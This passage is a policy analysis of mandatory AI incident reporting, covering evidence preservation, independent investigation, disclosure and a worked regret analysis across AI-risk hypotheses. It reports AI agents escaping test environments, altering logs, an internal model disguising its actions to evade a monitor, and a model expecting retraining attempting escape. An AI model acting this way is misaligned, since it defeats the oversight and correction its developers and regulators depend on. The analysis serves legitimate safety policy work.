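The European Commission already has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model and, where necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Its AI Office also receives incident reports on these models directly, which makes it easier to compare developers. Once the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems starts, those reports will mostly go to national authorities. If a hiring tool failed in the same way in Spain and Poland, each country's authority could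 then receive a single report that is hard to interpret on its own.

NIST and the NSA, which receive the voluntary reports, have technical expertise, but the guidance gives them no power to make a developer change anything. They would have to persuade the developer or pass the warning to an agency with more authority.

Some participants at a NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. Officials and developers could therefore agree on some responses in advance. For example, they could agree that if a system escapes twice by the same route, that kind of test will stop until an outsider has checked the repair.

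### What evidence should developers keep?

An investigator who arrives a month after an AI incident may find that the developer has replaced the model, rebuilt the test environment and deleted the logs. Under the federal guidance, as The Vanguard USA describes it, developers should preserve the model's weights and the environments in which it ran, to the extent that an investigation needs them. With both, an investigator can repeat the run. Before restarting any agents, the developer should check that its monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown controls work.

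According to TinyFish (2026), more than 120 organisations back a proposal called SAFE, which lists nine categories of evidence to preserve after an incident involving an AI agent. They include prompts, execution traces (the step-by-step record of a run), tool calls, agent identities, permissions and human approvals.

An investigator needs several kinds of record to interpret an incident. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database. The tool calls show that it issued the command, the permissions show that it was able to, and the prompt was only "tidy up the old files". Based on these three records, the agent seems to have acted far beyond its instructions. But the approval record shows that an employee clicked "yes" when the agent asked whether to delete the database. The company has a problem with its confirmation screen, and perhaps with its staff training, but it has much less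 reason to worry about loss of control. Without the approval record, the incident could have entered a register as a serious control incident.

TinyFish objects that a list of required evidence also determines which incidents institutions can recognise. For example, if a list left out the messages that agents leave for one another, investigators could miss coordination like that among OpenAI's agents. The objection is fair, but the list is still worth having as a minimum, as long as investigators can ask for more evidence.

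SAFE would offer less incentive to report. Reports would go to the alliance behind the proposal, not to an independent body like NASA, and a company that disclosed an incident would get no formal protection from penalties. The designers intend to remove identifying details from reports but had not built a way to do so by August 2026, when the proposal was still open for comment.

Detailed records also create a privacy problem. Prompts and outputs may contain medical histories, trade secrets or passwords, and participants in the NIST workshop noted that keeping them for investigators conflicts with protecting that information. NIST plans to revisit its logging guidance but has set no deadline. One partial solution is to delete most logs on a short schedule and preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone suspects an incident. That works only if someone suspects the incident before the logs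 are deleted, and Anthropic was slow to notice its model's false tip to police.

### Who should investigate?

The developer has advantages as an investigator because it knows how its systems fit together, already holds the records, and can start the same day. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach within weeks, while the NTSB took a year to finish investigating the Reagan collision.

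A developer investigating its own incident also has to judge its own decisions. The Reagan investigation shows how much can depend on an outside investigator, because its most important findings concerned the regulator, the FAA. If the FAA had investigated itself, it probably would not have put its own failure to act first among the causes.

Even the NTSB, with its legal powers and long experience, had trouble getting the facts. Homendy says the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information investigators requested. One safety specialist would not speak to them until she had retired. At a public hearing, the NTSB had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates for fear that the managers were influencing the answers. An outside group that investigates an AI company by invitation has less power to obtain information. A METR staff member told California senators that auditors are under "soft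 pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues.

California's new laws only partly fill this gap. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors. An audit checks whether a company meets a standard, while an accident investigation tries to explain why something went wrong, and the cause may be something no standard covers. Newsom's panel suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own, a rule that would also suit investigators.

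Developers and independent investigators can work together. In NTSB investigations, manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts, but the board writes the conclusions. An AI equivalent could let the developer do the first technical analysis, then give an independent team the original logs, the preserved model and the right to interview staff. Independent teams are expensive and experts are scarce, so each team should probably take only a few cases a year, including some near misses. The teams should also publish urgent findings early. The NTSB sent the FAA its recommendation on Route 4 less than six weeks after the collision, long before it had determined the cause.

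Independence doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. The NTSB can only recommend, and it had long urged wider use of cockpit equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In November 2024 the FAA responded to a recommendation about charter and commuter flights by declining to require more of this equipment. The NTSB found in a simulation that it could have alerted the crew of Flight 5342 to the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision, instead of about 20. A good rule for AI would require whoever receives a recommendation to accept or reject it publicly by a set date and give reasons. A similar rule for aviation wouldn't have forced the FAA to move Route 4, but it would have required the agency to explain its decision to the controllers.

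### How much should the public see?

A full account of how an agent escaped can help other developers fix the same vulnerability, but it can also help criminals exploit it and may expose the victim's network. If the account is kept confidential, though, the people with the strongest reason to fix the problem may never hear about it, as happened with the helicopter operators near Reagan National Airport.

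California strongly favours confidentiality. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions of reports sent to legislators and the governor may contain redactions. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary, according to National Law Review. Anonymity will be hard to achieve because the law covers only a handful of developers. Most readers would recognise the Hugging Face breach from a single sentence, and a summary vague enough to disguise it would help an engineer little.

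Other state actions may also make developers more guarded. In the same week that Newsom released the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Bonta's office also enforces SB 53 and may receive the incident reports. Even if the lawsuit is justified, a company lawyer will have it in mind when reviewing the next report.

Informing other developers before the public can reduce the conflict between publication and security. Other developers could receive the technical details in confidence within days, once the regulator had checked that the report was credible. The public account could wait until the developer had repaired the fault, with a fixed deadline so that a slow repair couldn't delay publication indefinitely. The federal guidance also favours telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, but leaves the decision to the developer.

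Some information can be published almost immediately. After the Reagan collision, the NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database showing where such encounters happen. An AI regulator could similarly publish quarterly counts of how often agents reached a forbidden network or altered a log, along with the number of runs developers had checked. Attackers would learn almost nothing from these figures about how to get in, and outsiders could use them to ask why one kind of failure kept recurring.

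## Is mandatory reporting worth having under every hypothesis about AI risk?

Mandatory AI incident reporting is a low-regret policy under all five risk hypotheses, provided that it supplements a government's other AI measures. It gives useful warning of severe harm under only two of them, growing misuse and gradual loss of control. A government that adopts it instead of stronger measures may regret it greatly, especially if AI systems escape control abruptly or hide what they are doing.

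### Regret and the value of information

The statistician Leonard Savage calculated a policy's regret by subtracting its result from the best result anyone could have achieved, given what turned out to be true. Suppose strict limits on AI agents cost 10 whether or not a particular danger is real, and avert a loss of 60 if it is. (The units could be billions of dollars, and all the numbers in this section's examples are invented.) If the danger is real, a government that waits loses 60 when it could have lost 10, so its regret is 50. If the danger isn't real, a government that imposes the limits has spent 10 unnecessarily, so its regret is 10.

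Better information should help the government choose. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can never lower a rational agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each is. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a similar argument in 1931.

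The proof compares choosing an action now with choosing after an observation. Someone who waits for the observation can pick the best action separately for each possible result. At worst, the same action is best whatever the result, and the observation makes no difference. In symbols, let f(j, k) be what action j contributes to expected utility when the observation has result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

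The left side is the expected utility of choosing after observing the evidence, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without it. The two are equal only if one action is best for every result, so evidence that could never change a decision has no value.

Now suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Waiting would lead to an average loss of 6 (10% of 60), less than the loss of 10 from the limits, so without further evidence they wait. A reporting duty might reveal a pattern, such as agents at several companies altering their own logs. The pattern has a probability of 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of six. Its overall probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

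| What officials see | Probability | Chance that the danger is real | Cheaper choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern | 15% | 40% | Impose limits | 10 |
| No pattern | 85% | About 5% | Wait | 2.8 |

With reporting, the expected loss is 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 2.8, or about 3.9, compared with 6 without it. Reporting is therefore worth having if it adds less than 2.1 in losses of its own. Reports that always showed whether the limits were needed would lower the expected loss by 5, because the government would then impose the limits only in the 10% of cases that required them.

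The value of the reports also depends on how undecided the officials are. If they thought the danger less than about 3% likely, they wouldn't impose limits even if the pattern appeared, and if they thought it more than about 31% likely, they would impose limits even if it didn't. In either case the reports would be worthless to them. Someone who is sure that AI is harmless, or that catastrophe is close, could therefore accept Good's theorem and still see no reason to pay for reports.

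### Four assumptions that fail

AI incident reporting violates four assumptions of Good's theorem: that evidence is free, that the agent interprets it correctly, that collecting it doesn't change what it measures, and that whoever receives it also makes the decision.

Cost is the easiest to account for, because a government can subtract it from the value of the reports. In the example, a reporting duty that cost 0.5 would still have a net value of 1.6.

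Reporting faces a harder problem when officials are systematically wrong about what a report means. Uncertain evidence is not a problem by itself, since *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents who learn something without becoming certain of it. But suppose that publicity after a famous breach makes companies report so many trivial events that the pattern has a probability of 0.6 even if the danger isn't real. Officials who still believe the figure is 0.1 will impose limits whenever they see the pattern, and their expected loss rises to 8.4, which is higher than it would be without the reports.

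Officials may also be unable to settle on a figure like 10%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible rules for how such agents should decide. For example, an official who puts the danger between 1% and 40% might have an even wider range after reading an ambiguous report. This exception matters here because there are no agreed probabilities for the five hypotheses.

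A duty to report can change how companies behave. If fear of having to report leads them to monitor less, and the probability of the pattern in the dangerous world falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the value of reporting drops from 2.1 to 0.6, even if officials know about the change. Developers can also change their models. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), from the website of a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticises companies for retraining a model until an unexpected behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. A developer that did this with every reportable behaviour might end up with agents that seldom trigger a report but are no safer.

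Finally, the official who reads the reports is rarely the person who can impose limits. If the pattern leads to action only half the time, reporting is worth half as much, about 1.05. Other parties may also have different goals. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

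### When reports reassure a government wrongly

Suppose officials now think the danger is 20% likely. Waiting would bring an average loss of 12, so without a reporting duty they would impose limits at once, for a loss of 10. With the duty, they check the reports first. They believe the pattern has a 60% chance of appearing if the danger is real, so if it doesn't appear, they lower their estimate of the danger to 10% and wait. They expect an average loss of 6.8 and think the duty has reduced their loss by 3.2.

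But suppose the true figure is 0.1, the same as in the safe world, perhaps because companies detect few incidents. The absence of a pattern then reveals nothing, and the danger is still 20% likely. Officials impose limits in the 10% of cases where a pattern appears by chance, and otherwise wait:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8

The reporting duty has made the officials worse off by 1.8, before counting the cost of the reports. With these numbers, the duty does harm whenever the true figure is below 0.28. The officials would have avoided this loss if they had known how incomplete the reports were, because they would have ignored the lack of reports and imposed the limits.

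The same mistake does much less damage when the government would have waited anyway. With a prior of 10%, believing the figure is 0.6 when it is really 0.1 raises the expected loss only from 6 to 6.4. False reassurance is therefore mainly a danger where a government might otherwise take stronger action. It is also a good reason to measure how complete reporting is, for instance with random audits or planted incidents, before treating a year with few reports as good news.

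### The argument over warning shots

Both examples assume that officials act once a danger looks probable enough. People who study AI risk have argued for years about whether officials would act after "warning shots". *What happened*, a 2026 analysis of the Hugging Face breach, defines these as incidents that may do little damage but show that similar events with a higher impact are possible.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known sceptical argument. It starts from an experiment, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire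 alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as people in every area. Any signs that it is close are "always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess had been easier to automate than they thought.

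The essay is about when AGI will arrive, so it doesn't directly show that incident reports are useless, but its reasoning also applies to them. The essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, made the same point about incidents after Bing Chat threatened its users in 2023. He argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that people disagree about whether the same incident is a warning or a minor, easily patched bug.

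Reactions to the Hugging Face breach from three sources with much the same facts fit that description. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a warning shot "for us and for the world". An expert interviewed by Scientific American expects people to look back on it as an inflection point in AI safety. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly familiar lessons, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code, and treats only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

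In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), posted under the username So8res, Soares is just as doubtful that governments would respond well to a clearer warning. The later piece with Yudkowsky gives COVID-19 as evidence. Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. The possibility alone might have been expected to end the riskiest experiments on viruses, but it did not. Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that a superintelligent system would give no warning, so any warning shot will come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

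Critics dispute both halves of this view. A reply to *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* objects that governments have acted strongly against other threats, so one poor response doesn't prove them hopeless. Participants in another discussion of the same essay mention the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the verified destruction of most chemical weapons. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that partial failures have become more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed. Developers replace models often, so a model that expects retraining might try a clumsy escape instead of waiting for a better chance. Models are also very good at some tasks and bad at others, so a model could easily overestimate what it can get away with.

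The events of 2026 support the critics on whether warnings will come, but they give less support to either side on what happens next. Within four months of the Hugging Face breach, the White House had demanded disclosure, federal agencies had published guidance, and experts advising California's governor had recommended emergency powers. That is more than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in 2025. But the federal guidance is voluntary, and California has not adopted the recommendations.

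*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours halting the development of more capable AI, lists the conditions a warning shot must meet to work. It has to be likely to happen, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and react against AI development instead of wanting more of it, and a policy response has to be ready. The essay applies most of these conditions to AI-assisted pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will lead to an adequate response.

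A reporting duty can help with some of these conditions by bringing out evidence earlier and helping to establish that an AI was responsible. It can't make an altered log file feel visceral, but a regulator who understands the log shouldn't need to be shocked. The duty could also create something close to a fire alarm if the law specified a response in advance. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey alarms partly because schools drill them to. If a statute required an independent inspection whenever two developers reported the same kind of escape within 90 days, officials could order one without first convincing everybody that the danger was real.

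### Testing the duty against each hypothesis

The fairest way to judge the reporting duty is to hold everything else fixed. The regret of having it is then the burden it imposes if it turns out not to help, and the regret of lacking it is the harm its warnings would have prevented.

If harm from AI stays modest, regulators should expect many reports of ordinary faults and few of agents that evade control. The reports would be good evidence of which products are faulty, and would usually arrive in time to prevent repeats. They would be weaker evidence of whether severe danger lies ahead, because a lack of reported incidents means little unless companies have looked hard for them. A government that required reporting would regret the paperwork, the monitoring and an occasional false alarm. Without the requirement, some accidents would recur, and the government might adopt heavier rules than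 it needed because it had no good record to show that they were unnecessary.

Growing misuse should produce reports from both victims and developers. Developers' reports are better evidence of misuse, because developers can often see the requests behind an attack. Outsiders can sometimes detect AI too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, where the sign of AI was that the attackers' code changed faster than people could have written it. Cyberattacks and fraud tend to recur, so a report of one can help prevent the next.

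Reporting would help much less with a pandemic. Investigators have not established the origin of COVID-19, and determining whether an AI model helped design a virus would be even harder. According to the same essay, a provider might keep the relevant conversations only if its safeguards had flagged them, and a careful criminal could divide the work among several accounts and models or avoid monitored models altogether. The first clear report might come after the virus had spread. So under the misuse hypothesis, a government would greatly regret lacking reports about cyberattacks, but mandatory reporting would probably do little to prevent a single disastrous biological attack.

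Mandatory reporting is most valuable if humans lose control of AI gradually. In that case, regulators should expect reports of agents that cross limits, share forbidden information or alter records, with the incidents becoming more serious over months or years. Early signs also seem to appear soon enough to act on. An OpenAI team noticed some weeks before the Hugging Face breach, although the leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know what the team had found. Without mandatory reporting, a government could miss such signs completely and lose its best chance to act while failures were still small.

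These reports distinguish between hypotheses about AI risk less well than they seem to, because careless testing produces similar incidents. An agent may reach the internet because it persistently looks for ways out or because an engineer left a connection open. One way to tell is to see whether escapes become rare once companies secure their test environments, as they should if careless testing is to blame. If agents keep finding new routes out of well-built environments, that is much stronger evidence that companies are losing control of them. A regulator can make this comparison only if companies keep reporting after the initial publicity fades and include the number of runs.

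Incident reporting may give little warning of a loss of control that is abrupt or concealed. If a system becomes dangerous suddenly, there may be no earlier incidents to report. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching a model in a clear attempt to subvert security and escape would be an adequate warning, but concedes that a model able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion of an article by the AI researcher, raises a similar worry about his proposed "canaries", signs that AI is approaching human level. They help only if there is ample time between the sign and the danger.

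Incident reports can still be useful when an AI agent hides its actions. To stay undetected, the agent has to succeed every time, and other people's records may contain traces it can't erase. If each of 1,000 runs had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing the agent, the chance of at least one exposure would be over 99%. *What happened* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI reported an internal model that had disguised its actions to evade a monitor. A confirmed report of this kind would be strong evidence, because ordinary software faults rarely involve hiding anything.

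However, copies of the same model don't fail independently. If one copy knows how to avoid a monitor, the others probably do too, so a thousand runs may offer little more chance of exposure than one. A system could also behave well until nobody could stop it, leaving no earlier misconduct to report. Reports can reveal hidden actions, but not intentions the system has never acted on. Finding those would require research into how models reason and tests designed to bring out the behaviour.

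Under this hypothesis, people should react strongly to a report of concealment but hardly at all to a lack of such reports. Reports from the public, which Cal OES accepts, are especially valuable because neither the agent nor its developer controls them. Not having mandatory reporting would still cause little regret, because the requirement would probably have produced no useful report.

Diffuse harm would produce almost no reports that fit the present laws. Under California's SB 53, for example, a catastrophic risk must involve deaths, injuries or losses from "a single incident", according to a State Assembly analysis. If millions of people slowly lost skills or friends through their use of AI, there would be no obvious day from which to count the reporting deadline. The few complaints that arrived would be weak evidence of harm from AI, since loneliness and poor judgement have many other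 causes. A government would regret the duty only for its cost and any false reassurance, and would regret much more its failure to fund long-term studies of users.

| Hypothesis | How well reports discriminate | In time? | Regret of having the duty | Regret of lacking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest harm | Well for faulty products; poorly for severe danger | Usually | Small: cost and some false alarms | Small to moderate: repeated faults, perhaps unnecessary rules |
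| Growing misuse | Fairly well if developers can trace requests | Often for cyberattacks and fraud; perhaps not for a pandemic | Small | Large for repeated attacks; small for a single hidden one |
| Gradual loss of control | Fairly well if reports include the number of runs | Probably | Small | Very large |
| Abrupt or concealed loss of control | Well if someone exposes concealment; otherwise hardly at all | Probably not | Small in money; very large if reports replace stronger measures | Small |
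| Diffuse harm | Poorly | Rarely | Small, unless silence delays better studies | Very small |

The fourth column supports the claim that the reporting duty is low-regret, but the second and third columns don't support the stronger claim that it gives warning under every hypothesis about AI risk. Someone who expects an abrupt loss of control can reasonably accept the duty as a small burden and still consider it nearly irrelevant to that danger.

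### Would a voluntary scheme do as well?

A legal duty has to be compared with the reporting that would happen without it. In the first worked example, the value of reporting is 5d − 0.9, where d is the probability that the pattern appears if the danger is real. This formula applies only when d is at least 0.18, because below that the pattern isn't convincing enough to act on. A voluntary scheme with d = 0.5 would be worth 1.6, so a mandate that raised d to 0.6 would add only 0.5. If d were only 0.3 under the voluntary scheme, the same mandate would add 1.5.

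Whether a mandate adds much to voluntary reporting probably depends on who else can see the incident. Voluntary reporting may work nearly as well when a fault is obvious to customers, because a company gains little by hiding what customers will publish anyway. Many of the incidents expected under the modest-harm hypothesis are of this kind. Companies also have good reasons to warn one another about criminals who attack them all.

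The mandate should add the most evidence when an agent oversteps its limits inside a developer's own systems and nobody outside knows. Reporting such an incident brings most of the embarrassment to the company and most of the benefit to its competitors and the public. These incidents also matter most for gradual loss of control. It is hard to say how much more a mandate would reveal, since no one has compared similar AI companies with and without one, and the hospital evidence shows that organisations often fail to report even when the law requires it.

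A mandate can also make an absence of reports slightly stronger evidence that there were no incidents if it requires companies to sign a statement that they looked for incidents and found none, since a company is less likely to lie than to keep quiet.

A mandate could still do worse than a voluntary scheme if fear of penalties pushed d below its voluntary level. That risk is a reason to require reporting for only a short list of events and keep voluntary channels for the rest.

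### What if reporting replaces stronger measures?

Officials can impose strict limits on agents at once, wait without requiring reports, or require reports and impose the limits only if the pattern appears. As before, the limits cost 10 and avert the loss of 60. The reporting duty costs 0.5. The pattern appears with probability 0.6 under gradual loss of control and 0.1 under each of the other two hypotheses. Each entry is the regret.

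| Hypothesis | Wait without reports | Require reports, then decide | Impose limits at once | Impose limits and require reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest harm | 0 | 1.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Gradual loss of control | 50 | 20.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Abrupt or concealed loss of control | 50 | 45.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Mandatory reporting is low-regret in the sense that adding it to another policy never raises regret by more than 1.5. But relying on the reporting duty alone does almost as badly as waiting without reports if the loss of control is abrupt or concealed.

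One cautious rule, popularised by Savage, is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that means imposing limits at once, which has a worst regret of 10, compared with 45.5 for reports alone. But the rule ignores probabilities. If officials were 95% sure that harm would stay modest, they might reasonably refuse to accept a loss of 10 for limits they would probably never need. The result also depends on the invented figures. If the limits caused a loss of 50 by delaying valuable medical research, waiting for reports would look much better.

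Displacement matters most when a government would have imposed limits without the reporting duty. Under gradual loss of control, the duty reduces expected loss as long as there is less than a 59% chance that the government would otherwise have imposed limits at once. Under abrupt or concealed loss of control, that threshold falls to 9%. Two people who agree on how reporting works could therefore still disagree about the law because they disagree about whether strict limits are politically achievable.

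There is little evidence so far that reporting laws have displaced other measures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the state chose transparency and disclosure over control or restrictions on capabilities. But the tougher SB 1047 had failed before legislators passed SB 53, and Casper and colleagues quote a veto message in which Governor Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". After the breach in 2026, OpenAI and the governor's experts proposed strengthening the law. Ziosi and co-authors also call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. One state's experience over one year can't show that displacement is rare, and the main incident behind those proposals was not reported under the law.

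Displacement could more plausibly come from federal law. If Congress adopted a modest reporting duty and barred states from going further, it could replace stronger rules across the country. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency may be too slow to protect the public from unexpected dangers, and that any federal law should give experts the authority to plan for and respond to an imminent catastrophe. This objection is strongest under the abrupt hypothesis, where there could be less than the 72 hours allowed for reporting in which to act.

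Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stronger reporting duty. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could then investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

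This definition improves on a list of harms because the developer must state beforehand what it expects not to happen. If the case claims that an agent cannot leave its test environment, an escape is reportable even if nobody is hurt. Ortega also intends the burden to stay low for systems that pose no national security threat and rise if dangerous capabilities appear, which should limit regret if harm stays modest. But the proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would need to be extended to internal testing, where most of the known incidents of 2026 began. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle write such cases before release.

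Stronger measures also work better with incident reports. A government that limited agents before it understood the danger would need to find out whether the limits were working and when it could relax them. A licensing authority would want to know if a licensed system had behaved in a way its developer said was impossible. Officials with emergency powers would find it hard to use them if nobody told them about an emergency.

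When lawmakers write the reporting duty, they can reduce the risk that it displaces other safeguards. They could state that an absence of reports is not a reason to postpone those safeguards, and set a date for deciding on them regardless of what the register contains. They could also avoid barring stricter rules. These provisions would not stop a legislature that wanted an excuse for delay, but they would rule out the claim that the reporting law was meant to settle the matter.
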